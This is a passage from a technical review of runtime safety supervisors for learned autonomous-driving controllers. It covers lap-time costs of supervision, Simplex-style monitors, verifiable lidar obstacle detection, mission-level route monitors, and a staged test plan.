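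Smoothness has to be measured separately because a car can be fast and still jerk its passengers about. A simple measure is the average change in steering angle from one step to the next,

(1/N)·Σ|u_k − u_{k−1}|

where N is the number of steps. *Safety with Agency* (2025), which concerns driver assistance in motorsport, points out that filters that wait until the edge of the safe set and then override the driver completely often intervene abruptly. Supervision can also make a car smoother, as it did on Lelkó and Németh's test car, where the learned controller's steering oscillated before the car left the track.

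### Lap times with and without the supervisor

The SZTAKI researchers have published several comparisons, including an early one in *Integration of Robust Control with Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Vehicle Motion* (Lelkó, Németh and colleagues, 2023). The Bahrain simulation comes from *Reinforcement Learning-Based Robust Vehicle Control for Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Tracking* (Lelkó, Németh and Gáspár, 2024), and the last row of the table comes from Lelkó and Németh (2024). All the cars are one-tenth scale, and the extra time is relative to the learned controller's time.

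| Test | Learned alone | Supervised | Extra time | Learned controller's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, steering only (2025) | 22.2 s | 22.7 s | 2.3% | Drove close to the edges of the track |
| Simulation, steering and speed (2023) | 59.95 s | 62.55 s | 4.3% | Broke the lateral limit three times |
| Simulation, Bahrain section (2024) | 32 s | 35 s | 9% | Strayed almost 0.8 m, twice the limit |
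| Real car (2023) | | | 9.5% | Left the track on the second lap |
| Real car (2024) | 11.05 s | 14.24 s | 29% | Left the track on the second lap |

The 2023 paper itself gives 4.2 percent for its simulation, because it divides the difference by the supervised time. The same calculation would lower the 2024 car's figure from 29 percent to 22 percent. Lelkó and Németh's 2025 paper also reports a real test with a 9.5 percent increase and a departure on the second lap. This may be the same test as in 2023, so the two reports shouldn't count as independent evidence.

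In the Bahrain simulation, only the supervised car stayed within the 0.4-metre limit. Part of the three-second loss therefore comes from the limit itself, since any controller must cut corners less to stay within it. Lelkó and Németh's experiments with reward weights give a rough idea of how large that part is. On a different simulated track, without a supervisor, a controller trained to stay within 0.29 metres took 8 percent longer than one that strayed 0.75 metres. The supervisor itself may therefore account for little of the 9 percent. Measuring its share would require a learned controller that stays within 0.4 metres on the Bahrain section by itself.

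### A fast lap that led to a crash

On the real car in 2024, the two first laps took 11.05 and 14.24 seconds. The difference is too large to be timing scatter. Sahin and colleagues drove ten laps of an oval with each version of their filter, and the lap times were about 18 seconds, with standard deviations of 0.07 seconds or less. A small car with a less accurate position estimate will vary more, but is unlikely to vary by three seconds.

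The 11.05-second lap is still a poor reference. The steering began to oscillate about 10 seconds into the run, before the lap was over, so the speed that gave this lap time also caused the crash. With one completed lap and one failure, p is 0.5, so the supervised car is faster per completed lap if a failure adds more than 3.2 seconds. Walking to the car and putting it back on the track takes longer than that. But two laps are far too few to estimate p, and a slightly slower learned controller might have finished every lap.

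The real-car comparison also lacks a lap time for the baseline alone, so nobody can calculate S. The supervised car would have kept 64 percent of the learned controller's advantage if the baseline had taken 20 seconds, but 19 percent if it had taken 15. The lower figure seems more likely because the supervised car's speed mostly followed the baseline's.

In another test from the 2025 paper, Lelkó and Németh ran all three controllers on a real car, at a constant 1.5 metres per second on a virtual track. The learned controller left the track in the same place almost every time, while the supervised car stayed on it. They compared the paths but not the lap times.

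### Most of the loss came from speed

The supervisor seems to reduce performance mainly by limiting speed. On the real car in 2024, it mostly left the learned steering alone and overrode the speed. The 2023 paper attributes its 9.5 percent performance loss to lower speeds in corners. In the 2025 simulation, supervising only the steering reduced performance by just 2.3 percent. An engineer could confirm that speed is the main cause by testing the supervisor with only its steering limit active, then with only its speed limit, but none of the papers does this.

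The limits in the Bahrain simulation help explain the loss. The supervisor allowed the car's speed to deviate from the baseline's by only 0.1 metres per second, so the car drove at nearly the baseline's speed whatever the network output. At an average of 3 metres per second, that deviation changes the time by about 3 percent, or roughly one second of the 35. The larger steering angles that the supervised car used to stay closer to the centreline also contributed to the loss.

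The baseline's speed in a bend is proportional to the square root of a_y,max, the permitted sideways acceleration. Setting a_y,max at half of what the tyres can deliver therefore lowers the speed in every bend by 29 percent. If the supervised car in the 2024 test drove the same path as the unsupervised one and was slower by the same proportion everywhere, its sideways acceleration was only 60 percent of the unsupervised car's. Raising a_y,max by a fifth would shorten the time in bends by about 9 percent.

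That change is risky without further measurements. The crash began when the car's body rolled and disturbed its laser scanner, so grip isn't the only limit. The designer would have to find the acceleration at which the position estimate starts to fail, and keep some grip in reserve for the steering deviation.

Filters without a deviation bound also act mainly on speed in corners. On the full-size car driven by Dallas and colleagues, the filter reduced the driver's torque request by more than 1,200 newton-metres on entry to the bends and intervened little on the straights. The reduction isn't all lost performance, because the bends required a lower speed and the driver failed to navigate at least one of them.

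### Whether a slow car needs the same bound

The 2023 design allowed deviations of 0.25 radians in steering and 0.3 metres per second in speed, while the Bahrain design allowed 0.15 and 0.1. But the 2023 car drove at up to 2 metres per second and the Bahrain car at up to 4. For a wheelbase of 0.3 metres, the formula v²·Δ/L gives a sideways acceleration at top speed of 3.3 m/s² for the 2023 steering bound and 8.0 m/s² for the Bahrain bound, so the wider bound requires less than half as much grip.

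A single bound for all speeds has to suit the fastest, so it is stricter than necessary at low speed, at least as far as grip is concerned. But a slow car can still drift out of its lane. In the model without tyre slip, a constant deviation moves the car equally far from the path at any speed. A speed-dependent steering bound should therefore respect both limits:

Δ_max(v) = min(Δ_path, a_Δ·L/v²)

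Here Δ_path is the largest deviation for which the baseline provably keeps the car in its lane, and a_Δ is the sideways acceleration reserved for the deviation. With Δ_path at 0.25 radians and a_Δ at 3.3 m/s², the bound is 0.25 radians up to 2 m/s, 0.11 radians at 3 m/s and 0.06 radians at 4 m/s. This bound gives the learned controller more freedom in tight bends, where the car is slow and cutting the corner saves time. LPV design suits a bound that varies with speed because the car measures its speed, but the baseline's proof would have to cover that variation.

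The speed bound should depend more on the road than on the speed itself. Suppose the baseline takes a bend with a 1.5-metre radius at 2.45 metres per second, which requires a sideways acceleration of 4.0 m/s². An extra 0.1 metres per second raises this to 4.3 m/s², and an extra 0.3 raises it to 5.0. On a straight, the same extra speed needs no sideways grip, though it lengthens the braking distance. A supervisor that checks the braking distance could therefore allow a much larger speed deviation there. On the 2024 test car, a looser speed bound on straights would probably recover more time than a wider steering bound, since the supervisor already accepted most of the learned steering.

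The published results fit this reasoning, since the simulation with the wider bounds and lower top speed had the smaller performance loss. But the two simulations used different tracks and networks, so they can't show how much of the difference the bounds caused.

### Lap times against predictive controllers

A comparison with a good predictive controller shows whether the supervised system is worth having. In Lelkó and Németh's simulations, learning model predictive control settled at 6.8 seconds per lap over its last 20 laps. The learned controller alone could lap faster, with a more aggressive speed profile. The supervisor brought the learned controller's steering and speed closer to the predictive controller's, and Lelkó and Németh judge the resulting lap time acceptable by comparison.

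The test conditions were unusually mild because Lelkó and Németh greatly reduced the noise and disturbances used in training, which the predictive controller wasn't robust enough to handle. The comparison is therefore fair on a clean track, but it leaves out the conditions in which a robust baseline should help most. The predictive controller also had the advantage of improving over repeated laps of one track, and it could plan 4.9 metres ahead at top speed.

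On another simulated track, Lelkó and Németh's controller was almost as fast as model predictive contouring control. They attribute the gap to their controller's speed limit of 3.5 metres per second. They also used a different low-level speed controller, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the supervisor.

Neither comparison shows clearly faster laps with the supervised system. Its measured advantage over predictive control is a shorter average computing time. If a vehicle's computer can run a predictive controller on time, there needs to be a reason other than speed to add a learned controller and a supervisor, such as a stronger guarantee.

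### Ways to reduce the cost

Better knowledge of the road lets a supervisor be less cautious. In Sahin and colleagues' simulations on unfamiliar tracks, allowing for a 10 percent error in grip reduced the average speed by 8 percent at a grip coefficient of 0.6, by 3 percent at 0.92 and by less than 1 percent at 1.2. Leaving out that allowance is safe only if the grip estimate is accurate. At a true coefficient of 0.92, errors of about 0.1 did no harm, but the car left the track in 40 percent of runs when the estimate was 0.2 too low and in 43 percent when it was 0.2 too high. Even a low estimate can be dangerous, because the car then responds more strongly than the filter expects.

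Sahin and colleagues also measured how lap time changes when a filter is used on a track missing from its training. On the full-size car, a filter trained on other circuits lapped an oval in 18.08 seconds. One trained on the test site's own layouts took 18.43 seconds, and one adapted with data from the site took 17.85. On a second, bean-shaped course, the filter trained on other circuits and the one trained on the site's layouts differed by only 0.08 seconds on laps of about 22 seconds. These differences are small enough that engineers may not need to retrain a filter for each road. However, there is no unfiltered lap on the real car for comparison, so the total effect of filtering on performance remains unknown.

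A switching supervisor saves time by returning control to the learned controller earlier. Jäger and colleagues' 2026 design replaced the 12.45-second dwell time of their earlier robot with a rule that returns control once the robot is inside the ellipsoid where the baseline provably converges. In simulation, the baseline drove for an average of 2.3 to 2.8 seconds per takeover, though part of the reduction comes from the newer design's faster baselines.

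A faster baseline does not always shorten the takeover. On the real robot's tightest circle, with a prediction of 15 periods, the 1.5-metre-per-second baseline took 12.7 seconds on average to recover, while the 1.0-metre-per-second baseline took 2.8 seconds. These averages cover only four and eight takeovers respectively, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but an engineer should measure recovery time on the bends the vehicle will encounter.

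Training can reduce the number of corrections. Zhou and colleagues trained their drifting planner with the filter active. The filter changed the planner's output heavily at first and much less later, as the planner learned to propose smoother curves.

Another option is to train a network to imitate an expert whose commands have already passed through a filter. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) compared two networks on a simulated track, both driving without a filter. The network that imitated the unfiltered expert lapped the track in 5.144 seconds and broke the limits in 55 of 360 runs. The network that imitated the filtered expert took 5.189 seconds, less than 1 percent longer, and broke them in 24. Because violations remained in 7 percent of runs, the vehicle still needs the supervisor, but the supervisor should have fewer unsafe commands to correct.

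In residual learning, the learned controller outputs the deviation itself, as a correction to an existing controller. *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (2025) reports that such a controller cut lap times on a real F1TENTH car by up to 11.5 percent compared with the previous state of the art. A controller that builds on a baseline can therefore still achieve a large gain, but this result doesn't show how much of the gain would remain under a proven limit on the correction.

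*Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization* (2026) gradually removes the base controller during training, until the network drives alone. This method drove real one-tenth-scale cars better than the other methods tested. A supervised car could use the resulting network as its learned controller, but it would still need a separate baseline for its safety argument. The car would then benefit from the improvement only as far as the bound on deviation from that baseline allowed.

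Lelkó, Németh and Gáspár (2025), in *Robust H∞ Control Synthesis with Learning in Additive Form for Autonomous Vehicles*, instead design the H-infinity baseline and the learned controller in a joint optimisation that alternates between the two. This could bring the baseline's commands closer to the network's, so that the same Δ_max removes less of the network's advantage. But replacing the network may then require a new baseline, which gives up some of the modularity that made the original design attractive.

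## Handling traffic, perception errors and route choices

Researchers measured these lap times on tracks with fixed edges and no traffic. On a road, another driver can make a safe situation dangerous within a second. The supervisor's information about that driver also comes only from sensors and perception software, which can be wrong.

### The safe set moves with the traffic

A car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 20 metres behind another car at the same speed. If both can brake at a deceleration a, and the rear car starts braking t seconds after the front one, the rear car needs a gap of at least

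d = v·t + (v² − v_ahead²)/(2a)

With t at 0.2 seconds and a at 8 m/s², that is 4 metres, so the rear car is well inside its recoverable set. The front car then swerves into the next lane and reveals a stationary lorry 25 metres from the rear car. Now v_ahead is zero and the rear car needs 29 metres to stop, so it has left the recoverable set even though its learned controller made no error.

The induction behind switching fails here because it assumes that only the car's own commands can take it out of the set. A designer can repair the proof by adding an assumption about other road users, for instance that a stationary vehicle may be hidden directly in front of the car ahead. That assumption would limit the rear car in this example to about 18.5 metres per second. A more optimistic assumption allows a higher speed, but the proof then covers fewer situations.

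If the perception software misses the lorry altogether, limiting the learned controller's deviation from the baseline doesn't help. Both controllers work from the same list of objects, so both command a steady 20 metres per second. The deviation is zero and the predicted gap passes every check. Switching fails in the same way if the monitor also relies on that list.

### Cruise control with distance and speed limits

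Németh applied his supervisor to a cruise control that saves energy while keeping a safe distance and staying within a speed range. The unverified component is a predictive optimiser that plans the car's speed from the slopes, speed limits and traffic ahead. In *Guaranteed performances for a learning-based eco-cruise control using robust LPV method*, Németh, Gáspár and Szabó (2021) use a learned agent instead, to reduce onboard computation. They report that the system keeps its guaranteed performance even when the agent performs badly.

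Besides the gap conditions for the vehicles ahead and behind, the force F must satisfy

v + (F + F_d)·T/m ≤ v_max + S

v + (F − F_d)·T/m ≥ v_min − S

where F_d is the largest disturbance expected from hills and wind, and T is the prediction time. S is normally zero. If no force meets all the conditions, the supervisor sets S to a large value, which removes the speed limits and keeps the gap conditions. This lets the car stop behind a traffic jam even though v_min is above zero. It doesn't help a car caught between two close vehicles, because S relaxes only the speed limits.

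Németh simulated three situations:

- On a model of the Hungarian M1 motorway, the vehicle ahead stopped in congestion. The supervised car kept the required 20 metres.
- On a two-lane road, the car was overtaking a slower vehicle while a faster one approached from behind. The optimiser received the faster vehicle's movements by radio. When the radio delay rose from 0.05 to 0.5 seconds, the optimiser accelerated too little and the gap fell below 20 metres. The supervised car kept the distance.
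- On the M1 again, a badly filtered signal made the optimiser's commands oscillate, and the car left its permitted range of 100 to 135 kilometres per hour. With the supervisor it stayed within the range.

The second simulation is the most instructive about perception errors because the supervisor measured the gap with an onboard sensor, while the optimiser relied on the delayed radio messages. If both had used the radio, the supervisor would have been checking the command against the same outdated positions.

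In the congestion test, the car received advance notice of the slow traffic and began slowing a kilometre before it. The gap condition alone might have triggered braking too late. If a car is coasting at 30 metres per second towards a stationary vehicle, with T at one second, a required gap of 20 metres and a worst-case term of −6 m/s² for the vehicle ahead, the condition first triggers braking at a distance of 53 metres. Stopping from that speed at 8 m/s² takes 56 metres, so the car would hit the vehicle.

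### Crossing an intersection

Németh's intersection design also supervises only acceleration. Each vehicle has a position s along its route, which is zero at the centre of the intersection and negative before it. The automated car, with position s₁, must satisfy

s₁² + s_j² ≥ 8²

for each of the three nearest vehicles whose routes cross its own, with distances in metres. If another vehicle is at the centre, for example, the automated car must be at least eight metres away from it.

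For each of these vehicles, the automated car can go first or second. The supervisor solves up to eight small quadratic programs per step, one for each combination of these orders, and picks the solution closest to the learned command. The learned agent trained in 500 simulated scenarios with up to seven vehicles. Its reward combined distance travelled with a penalty on strong acceleration and braking.

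In one test, the automated car and two crossing vehicles all approached at 50 kilometres per hour. The automated car slowed to 18 kilometres per hour and let both pass. When one of the others started at 30 kilometres per hour instead, the automated car crossed between them. In a test with seven vehicles, it let four pass and then crossed ahead of the last two. Its distance from each of the nearest vehicles, as defined by the formula, stayed above eight metres.

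The baseline contributed little to these results. It accelerates towards the speed limit without considering other vehicles, and in the test with seven vehicles it commanded 3 m/s² when the car needed to brake. The learned command was also unacceptable for most of the crossing. A tight bound around this baseline would have caused a collision, but the supervisor could choose any command between full braking and full throttle, so there was no deviation bound in the usual sense.

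Németh's formula moves the reference speed along with the actual speed, so the gap between them stays small whatever the car does. He nevertheless presents the small gap as evidence that the baseline works well.

The collision condition has a more serious problem. It covers only the next step of 0.05 seconds, so if used exactly as stated, it would permit full speed until braking could no longer help. Németh replaces it with a linear condition to simplify the computation. This in effect requires the vehicles to stay eight metres apart if they continue at their present speeds. The linear condition covers a much longer period, but it can be impossible to meet. At the start of the first test, the automated car was 40 metres from the centre and a crossing vehicle was 36 metres away. To meet the condition by going second, the automated car would have had to slow from 50 to about 41 kilometres per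 hour within one step, but braking at 4 m/s² would slow it by less than one kilometre per hour in that time.

One of the two linear inequalities in the thesis also has the wrong sign, which would allow the car to drive into the conflict. Since the simulated car behaved sensibly, its software probably differed from the printed equations. An engineer rebuilding the design should require a path to a safe stop before the intersection, unless the car can clear the intersection in time.

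### A parked car pulls out

In 2023, Németh and colleagues tested their steering supervisor with a human driver in a simulator. A motor turned the steering wheel to the angle the system commanded, and the driver could resist it. The neural network, which imitated recorded driving, received the speed and the path's position at 25 points over the next 50 metres.

After about 4.5 seconds, a parked car suddenly pulled into the road. The driver kept the wheel straight, which would have caused a collision. The network steered away, but not sharply enough, because its training data contained no sudden evasive manoeuvres. The LPV baseline and the supervisor increased the steering, and the simulated car passed the obstacle without touching it.

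This is a good example of a baseline correcting a network in a situation outside its training data, but neither controller has an input for obstacles. They avoided the car because the simulator gave them a new path around it. On a real road, perception software would have to detect the moving car, and a planner would have to find the new path in time. If the perception software had missed the car, the supervisor would have kept the vehicle close to a path that led into it.

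### A simple detector beside the learned one

In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) add a second obstacle detector that they can analyse mathematically. They reviewed four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In three of them, the automated system had not detected a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in the vehicle's path. In the fourth, the system ignored a pedestrian because it kept changing its classification of her.

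A car can avoid an obstacle without identifying it, using only the obstacle's distance, with a known maximum error, and the part of the road it blocks. Bansal and colleagues therefore use Depth Clustering, an existing algorithm that separates the road surface from everything standing on it. The algorithm works with lidar, which measures distances with laser beams.

A rotating lidar has several beams stacked at different angles. On a flat road, a line between the points where one beam and the next land is horizontal. If the next beam hits an upright surface, the line tilts upwards. The algorithm marks an obstacle if the tilt changes by more than 10 degrees from one pair of beams to the next.

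If two neighbouring beams hit the same vertical surface, the line turns from horizontal to vertical in two steps. These add up to 90 degrees, so at least one of them is 45 degrees or more and the algorithm always detects the obstacle. If only one beam hits the surface, detection depends on the angle. The beams spread apart with distance, so a distant obstacle must be taller to be certain of detection. Bansal and colleagues summarise this as

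y ≥ a·x + b

where y is the obstacle's height, x its distance, and a and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm. They first derived this bound in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022).

The proof requires every beam that hits something solid to return a signal, which black, transparent or highly reflective surfaces can prevent. At least one beam must land on the road before the obstacle, and the obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit it, which means about 18 centimetres at 75 metres for the lidar used in the road data. The proof covers only the step that separates the road from obstacles. The complete algorithm then filters out noise and groups the points, and an error in those steps could still cause an obstacle to be missed.

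Bansal and colleagues checked the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public driving data. Of 98,224 labelled objects, 7,565 posed a collision risk and were far enough away for the proof to apply. An automatic comparison found 163 possible misses. The researchers inspected these by hand and concluded that none was a real miss, attributing 153 to inaccurate labels and ten to an obstacle that the detector had split into several parts. The result supports the proof, but many of the 7,565 cases are the same vehicle in successive frames, so they are far from independent.

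### From detection range to maximum speed

If the car must be able to stop within the range where detection is certain, its speed must not exceed

v_max = √((a·L)² + 2·a·D) − a·L

Here a is the braking deceleration, L the longest delay before braking begins, and D the detection range minus a safety margin. (The paper prints the last term inside the square root, but its numerical result matches the formula given here.)

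In the simulated car, a was 7.5 m/s² and L was 0.01 seconds. For obstacles at least 0.75 metres high, Bansal and colleagues obtained a speed of 17.71 metres per second, or 64 kilometres per hour. This corresponds to a detection range of about 21 metres, although the lidar has a range of 100 metres. The table shows the formula's results under other conditions.

| Condition | Range | Maximum speed |
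|---|---|---|
| Published case | 21 m | 64 km/h |
| Delay of 0.048 s instead of 0.01 s | 21 m | 63 km/h |
| Wet road that halves the braking | 21 m | 45 km/h |
| Haze | 10 m | 44 km/h |
| Dense fog | 1 m | No guarantee |
| Denser lidar, as in the Waymo data | 75 m | 120 km/h |

The second row uses the longest computing times that Bansal and colleagues measured, which total almost five times the delay in their calculation. The effect on speed is small, but real brakes and the interval between lidar scans would add more delay. The haze and fog rows follow the paper's rule of thumb that haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. At a range of one metre, the beams of a roof-mounted lidar don't reach the road, so the proof no longer applies. The last row shows that better hardware can make the method practical at motorway speeds in clear weather.

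The safety layer compares the obstacles it detects with those that the learned detector has found. If the learned detector has missed one that the car could hit before stopping, the safety layer commands an emergency stop. It does nothing about an obstacle that both have found, even if the planner steers towards it. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer. Hitting it may be less bad than hitting another car, and their safety layer can't make that judgement.

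The simulations used Apollo 5.0, a complete driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. The car started at 5 to 40 metres per second, with a stationary vehicle 10 to 100 metres ahead. Over 2,400 runs, Bansal and colleagues compared three arrangements: Apollo alone, a car that braked immediately, and Apollo with the safety layer but with the obstacle deleted from its detections. The safety layer had the same outcomes as immediate braking below 17.71 metres per second, but more collisions above that speed.

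Perception Simplex's guarantee applies to obstacles that are stationary or moving away. An oncoming vehicle can still hit a car that has stopped, and emergency braking on a motorway also endangers the vehicle behind. Unlike Németh's cruise control, Perception Simplex has no condition for traffic behind the car.

### Letting the two layers cooperate

A full stop is unnecessarily disruptive when the car could have driven around the obstacle. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) therefore lets information pass in both directions between the learned layer and the safety layer.

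When the learned layer proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer first sends it the violated constraint, such as the position of the missed obstacle. The learned layer then computes a new action. If the new action passes the safety check, the car executes it. Otherwise the car brakes. The safety theorem for this exchange makes three assumptions:

- Any action that passes the check really does satisfy the safety constraints.
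- The car starts in a set of states from which the safety layer always has a safe action that keeps the car in the set.
- The safety layer is operating under the conditions for which its designers proved it.

The theorem then establishes that each executed action satisfies the constraints. This guarantee extends to a whole drive only if the constraints also require every accepted action to leave the car in the set from the second assumption. The learned layer also needs a deadline, because the car keeps approaching the obstacle while the layer recomputes.

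The safety layer may use some outputs of the learned layer. Safety engineers normally forbid this, since a fault in a network could then disable the component meant to catch it. Bansal and colleagues represent the software as a graph in which faults can spread along the links between modules. The graph has no loops, and all its paths end in one planning or control module.

The safety layer may use a learned output only if that output neither feeds the learned obstacle detector nor depends on it, directly or indirectly. Lane detection meets this condition. The safety layer can't use a preprocessing module that feeds the detector, because one fault there could affect both the detector and the safety layer. It also can't use outputs that depend on the detector, because they would create loops that the proof doesn't cover.

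Under these conditions, a missed obstacle alone can't cause an unsafe command as long as lane detection is correct. If both fail, the risk is higher than with Perception Simplex. Let p be the probability that a lane fault makes the final command unsafe, q the same for a missed obstacle, and r the probability that a lane fault corrupts the safety layer. When both faults are present, the probability of an unsafe command is

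- p + q − p·q for the learned layer alone,
- p for Perception Simplex,
- p + q·r − p·q·r for Synergistic Simplex.

If all three are 0.5, these come to 75, 50 and 62.5 percent. Bansal and colleagues argue that safe driving requires correct lane detection anyway, just as it requires working brakes. That is reasonable for the risk of drifting out of the lane, but a misplaced lane line can now also make the safety layer treat an obstacle in the car's path as harmless, which can't happen in Perception Simplex.

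Simultaneous faults may not be rare either. In the tested system, TransFuser++, one end-to-end network detects both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data, so glare or an unusual road surface could affect both outputs. The two outputs are independent in the graph because neither feeds the other, but their failures could still be correlated.

Bansal and colleagues tested the safety layer in the driving simulator CARLA, running each arrangement ten times with a stationary obstacle that the learned layer had missed and no other traffic. The safety layer braked for obstacles in the car's own lane, released the throttle for those in a neighbouring lane and did not respond to the rest.

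| | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane | Average time of completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned layer alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.53 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.30 s |
| With lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.14 s |

Lane information clearly reduced unnecessary stops, although the car was still almost five seconds slower than the learned layer alone. TransFuser++ can't accept external constraints, so Bansal and colleagues tested recomputation separately, in the nuPlan simulator. The car completed 29 of 39 routes with an obstacle in its lane, usually by changing lanes before it had to brake. Bansal and colleagues did not run a comparison in nuPlan without recomputation, and they did not test both directions of communication together.

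The proof still assumes stationary obstacles and working sensors. The simulated lidar delivered only two measurements per second, so a car at 10 metres per second would travel five metres between them. An engineer calculating the maximum speed has to include that delay in L.

### Safe commands on the wrong route

A safe command can still be wrong. If a planner picks the wrong motorway exit, the baseline follows that path as accurately as it would the right one, and the deviation can be zero throughout. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) adds a monitor for this kind of mistake.

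The monitor receives the required checkpoints, destination, restricted areas and remaining fuel budget. Before the car executes a high-level command, such as a change of lane or speed, the monitor predicts the next few steps. It rejects the command if the car would come too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road, or if the car could no longer complete its route. If the monitor rejects a command, the car follows its lane and slows down.

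Tsai and Hariri inserted faults into the planner's commands in highway-env, a simple traffic simulator. The faults made the car skip checkpoints, enter restricted areas or waste its budget. They tested each method in 108 runs.

| Monitor | Routes completed | Faults detected | Runs entering a restricted area |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Simplex, vehicle safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% |
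| Present state of the route | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Predicted safety and route | 73% | 59% | 15% |

The Simplex monitor detected no route faults because it had no information about the route. The monitor in the third row, which checks only the present state, detected many faults but completed no more routes, because it often detected them too late to correct them. The full monitor completed more routes when it predicted further ahead, with 54 percent completed at two steps and 72 percent at four.

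In a smaller test with 36 runs per method, the commands came from a network trained by reinforcement learning to drive on highways. It completed 28 percent of the routes without a monitor, 25 percent with a vehicle-safety monitor and 75 percent with the full monitor. The network had not been trained for these routes, so its low score without a monitor is weak evidence about learned planners in general.

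The monitor also rejected up to 11 percent of acceptable commands in runs without faults, depending on the prediction length. The completion rates for those runs are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests a very small sample.

The full monitor failed in 30 of its 108 runs, and the fallback had already intervened in all 30, so better detection wouldn't solve most of the remaining failures. In 24 of them, the car violated a vehicle-safety limit, not just a route requirement. The fallback has no proven recoverable set, so rejecting a bad command doesn't ensure that the replacement is safe. When little time remains, slowing down can also keep the car from reaching its destination. Tsai and Hariri propose stronger recovery control and replanning. The recomputation step in Synergistic Simplex could provide the replanning, but the car would still need a proven fallback when the planner finds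 no acceptable route.

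## Testing a supervised vehicle and arguing that it is safe

In every run that failed despite Tsai and Hariri's full monitor, the fallback had already intervened. Engineers who first test the complete system with its trained network find such a weakness late, and then have to work out which component caused it. It is easier to test the baseline first, since everything else relies on it, and add the trained network last.

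### A test plan in five steps

| Test | What a pass shows | What a failure looks like in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline alone, at several speeds, loads and levels of grip | The vehicle responds as the model predicts | More overshoot than calculated, or steering at its stop |
| 2. Worst allowed command | The calculated error limit survives a hostile learned controller | Lateral error above the limit while the deviation is within Δ_max |
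| 3. Sensor noise, delay and missed deadlines | The assumptions about measurement and timing have a margin | Growing oscillation, rapid alternation between controllers, or an old u_L repeated for many steps |
| 4. Forced infeasible optimisation | The emergency rule stops the vehicle safely | Repeated emergency braking, or a step without a new command |
| 5. Trained controller | The system performs well and rarely has to intervene | Command stuck at the bound on ordinary roads |

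For every control step, the log should contain u_L, u_R, the executed command, the measured state, the predicted error, the solver's result and the computing time. Zheng and colleagues recommend linking each failure to the conditions, assumptions and history that led to it, so engineers can group failures by cause instead of only counting them.

The first test sets the deviation to zero and repeats a simple manoeuvre under different conditions. For example, the two-state car with k₂ = 0.5 starts on a straight road, parallel to the path and half a metre to one side. The model predicts that the car will return to the path and overshoot by 8 centimetres. If tyre slip has halved its response to steering, it overshoots by 15 centimetres. With the halved response, the worst error under the bounded deviation is 0.56 metres instead of 0.42, so the calculated limit no longer applies, even though both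 runs look harmless.

Nesti and colleagues ran a related check on their pendulum in simulation. They varied the model's parameters by 5 percent and tested points on the boundary of the baseline's estimated recoverable set. The baseline recovered from all of them. For a car, 5 percent would be too small a variation, because rain alone can halve the grip.

### Why the trained controller can't test the guarantee

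The guarantee is meant to hold for any learned controller, so a test with one trained network provides little evidence for it. A good network usually steers the car towards its path, so the deviations that would push it farthest away never occur. The second test therefore replaces the network with a few lines of code that output the most harmful command.

For the two-state car, where positive angles steer left, this code proposes u_R + 2Δ_max while the car is moving left and u_R − 2Δ_max while it is moving right. The supervisor should clip both proposals to within Δ_max of u_R, so the test also checks the clipping. At 10 metres per second, the deviation changes sign every 18 metres. A straight of about 55 metres allows three swings, and the last should reach 0.415 metres, just under the calculated limit of 0.417.

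Random commands are a poor test. If the code draws a new deviation from within the bound every 50 milliseconds, most of the effects cancel, and the lateral error is typically about 4 centimetres. Thousands of runs could pass without coming near the limit.

Engineers should run the worst-command test twice, first with the check on predicted lateral error switched off, so that only the deviation bound protects the car, and then with the check on. The first run should take place in simulation or on a wide test area. If the car exceeds the calculated limit in that run, the baseline is faulty or the model is inaccurate, even if the second run looks safe. Engineers should then repeat both runs in bends at the highest speed the supervisor permits.

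In a switching design, the worst command is limited only by what the actuators can deliver. Jäger and colleagues used the baseline, with its turning command reversed, as the learned controller. That fault is severe but not the worst possible, because with their settings the baseline commands little more than 2 radians per second near the path, while the robot can turn at up to 6.5.

### Injecting faults and forcing the optimiser to fail

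The third test adds noise and delay to the measurements in small steps until the vehicle begins to weave. The two-state car at 10 metres per second should begin to weave at a delay of about 0.36 seconds. If it weaves at a much shorter delay, some part of the real loop is slower than modelled. Engineers should also inject constant measurement errors, because filtering removes noise but not an offset.

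Tests should pause the network and the baseline separately, because a late command from each has different consequences. If the network stops, its last command, u_L, may remain in memory, and the supervisor will keep using it. The car may then drive badly, but the deviation is still within Δ_max, so the proof still holds. If the baseline stops, the supervisor measures the deviation from an outdated u_R, and the proof no longer applies. Every message needs a time stamp or counter, and the supervisor should set Δ to zero when u_L is too old.

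The monitor on Nesti and colleagues' pendulum checks for fresh messages in this way. The control loop runs every 4 milliseconds, and the complete exchange with the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds over 10,000 samples. No sample was late, but the slowest finished only 24 microseconds before the deadline. The samples also cover just 40 seconds of operation, so a longer test may well find missed deadlines.

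Rapid switching between controllers in the log usually means that the monitor hands control back too early or that a noisy measurement lies close to a threshold. Jäger and colleagues found a related pattern on their robot, a takeover that lasted a single control period. The robot's software had recomputed the path, which made the estimated curvature jump and triggered the takeover even though the robot was not in danger.

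For the fourth test, engineers can make the solver report failure, return nothing or answer too late. This tests the software, but they must also put the vehicle in a state from which no permitted command satisfies the error limit, such as a small car that has run wide in a bend and points outwards. The emergency rule should take effect in the same control step and keep the car on the track until it stops. If the log shows braking, recovery and more braking before the same bend on every lap, the supervisor probably doesn't predict far enough ahead to slow the car in time.

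The trained network drives only after that. It starts in simulation, where engineers run it with the supervisor on and off to compare speed and smoothness. A command at the bound is normal in the second test, but on an ordinary road, a command that stays there for seconds means that the two controllers keep disagreeing. The bound may be too tight, the network may be in unfamiliar conditions, or the controllers may be following different paths.

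### Where the monitor's thresholds come from

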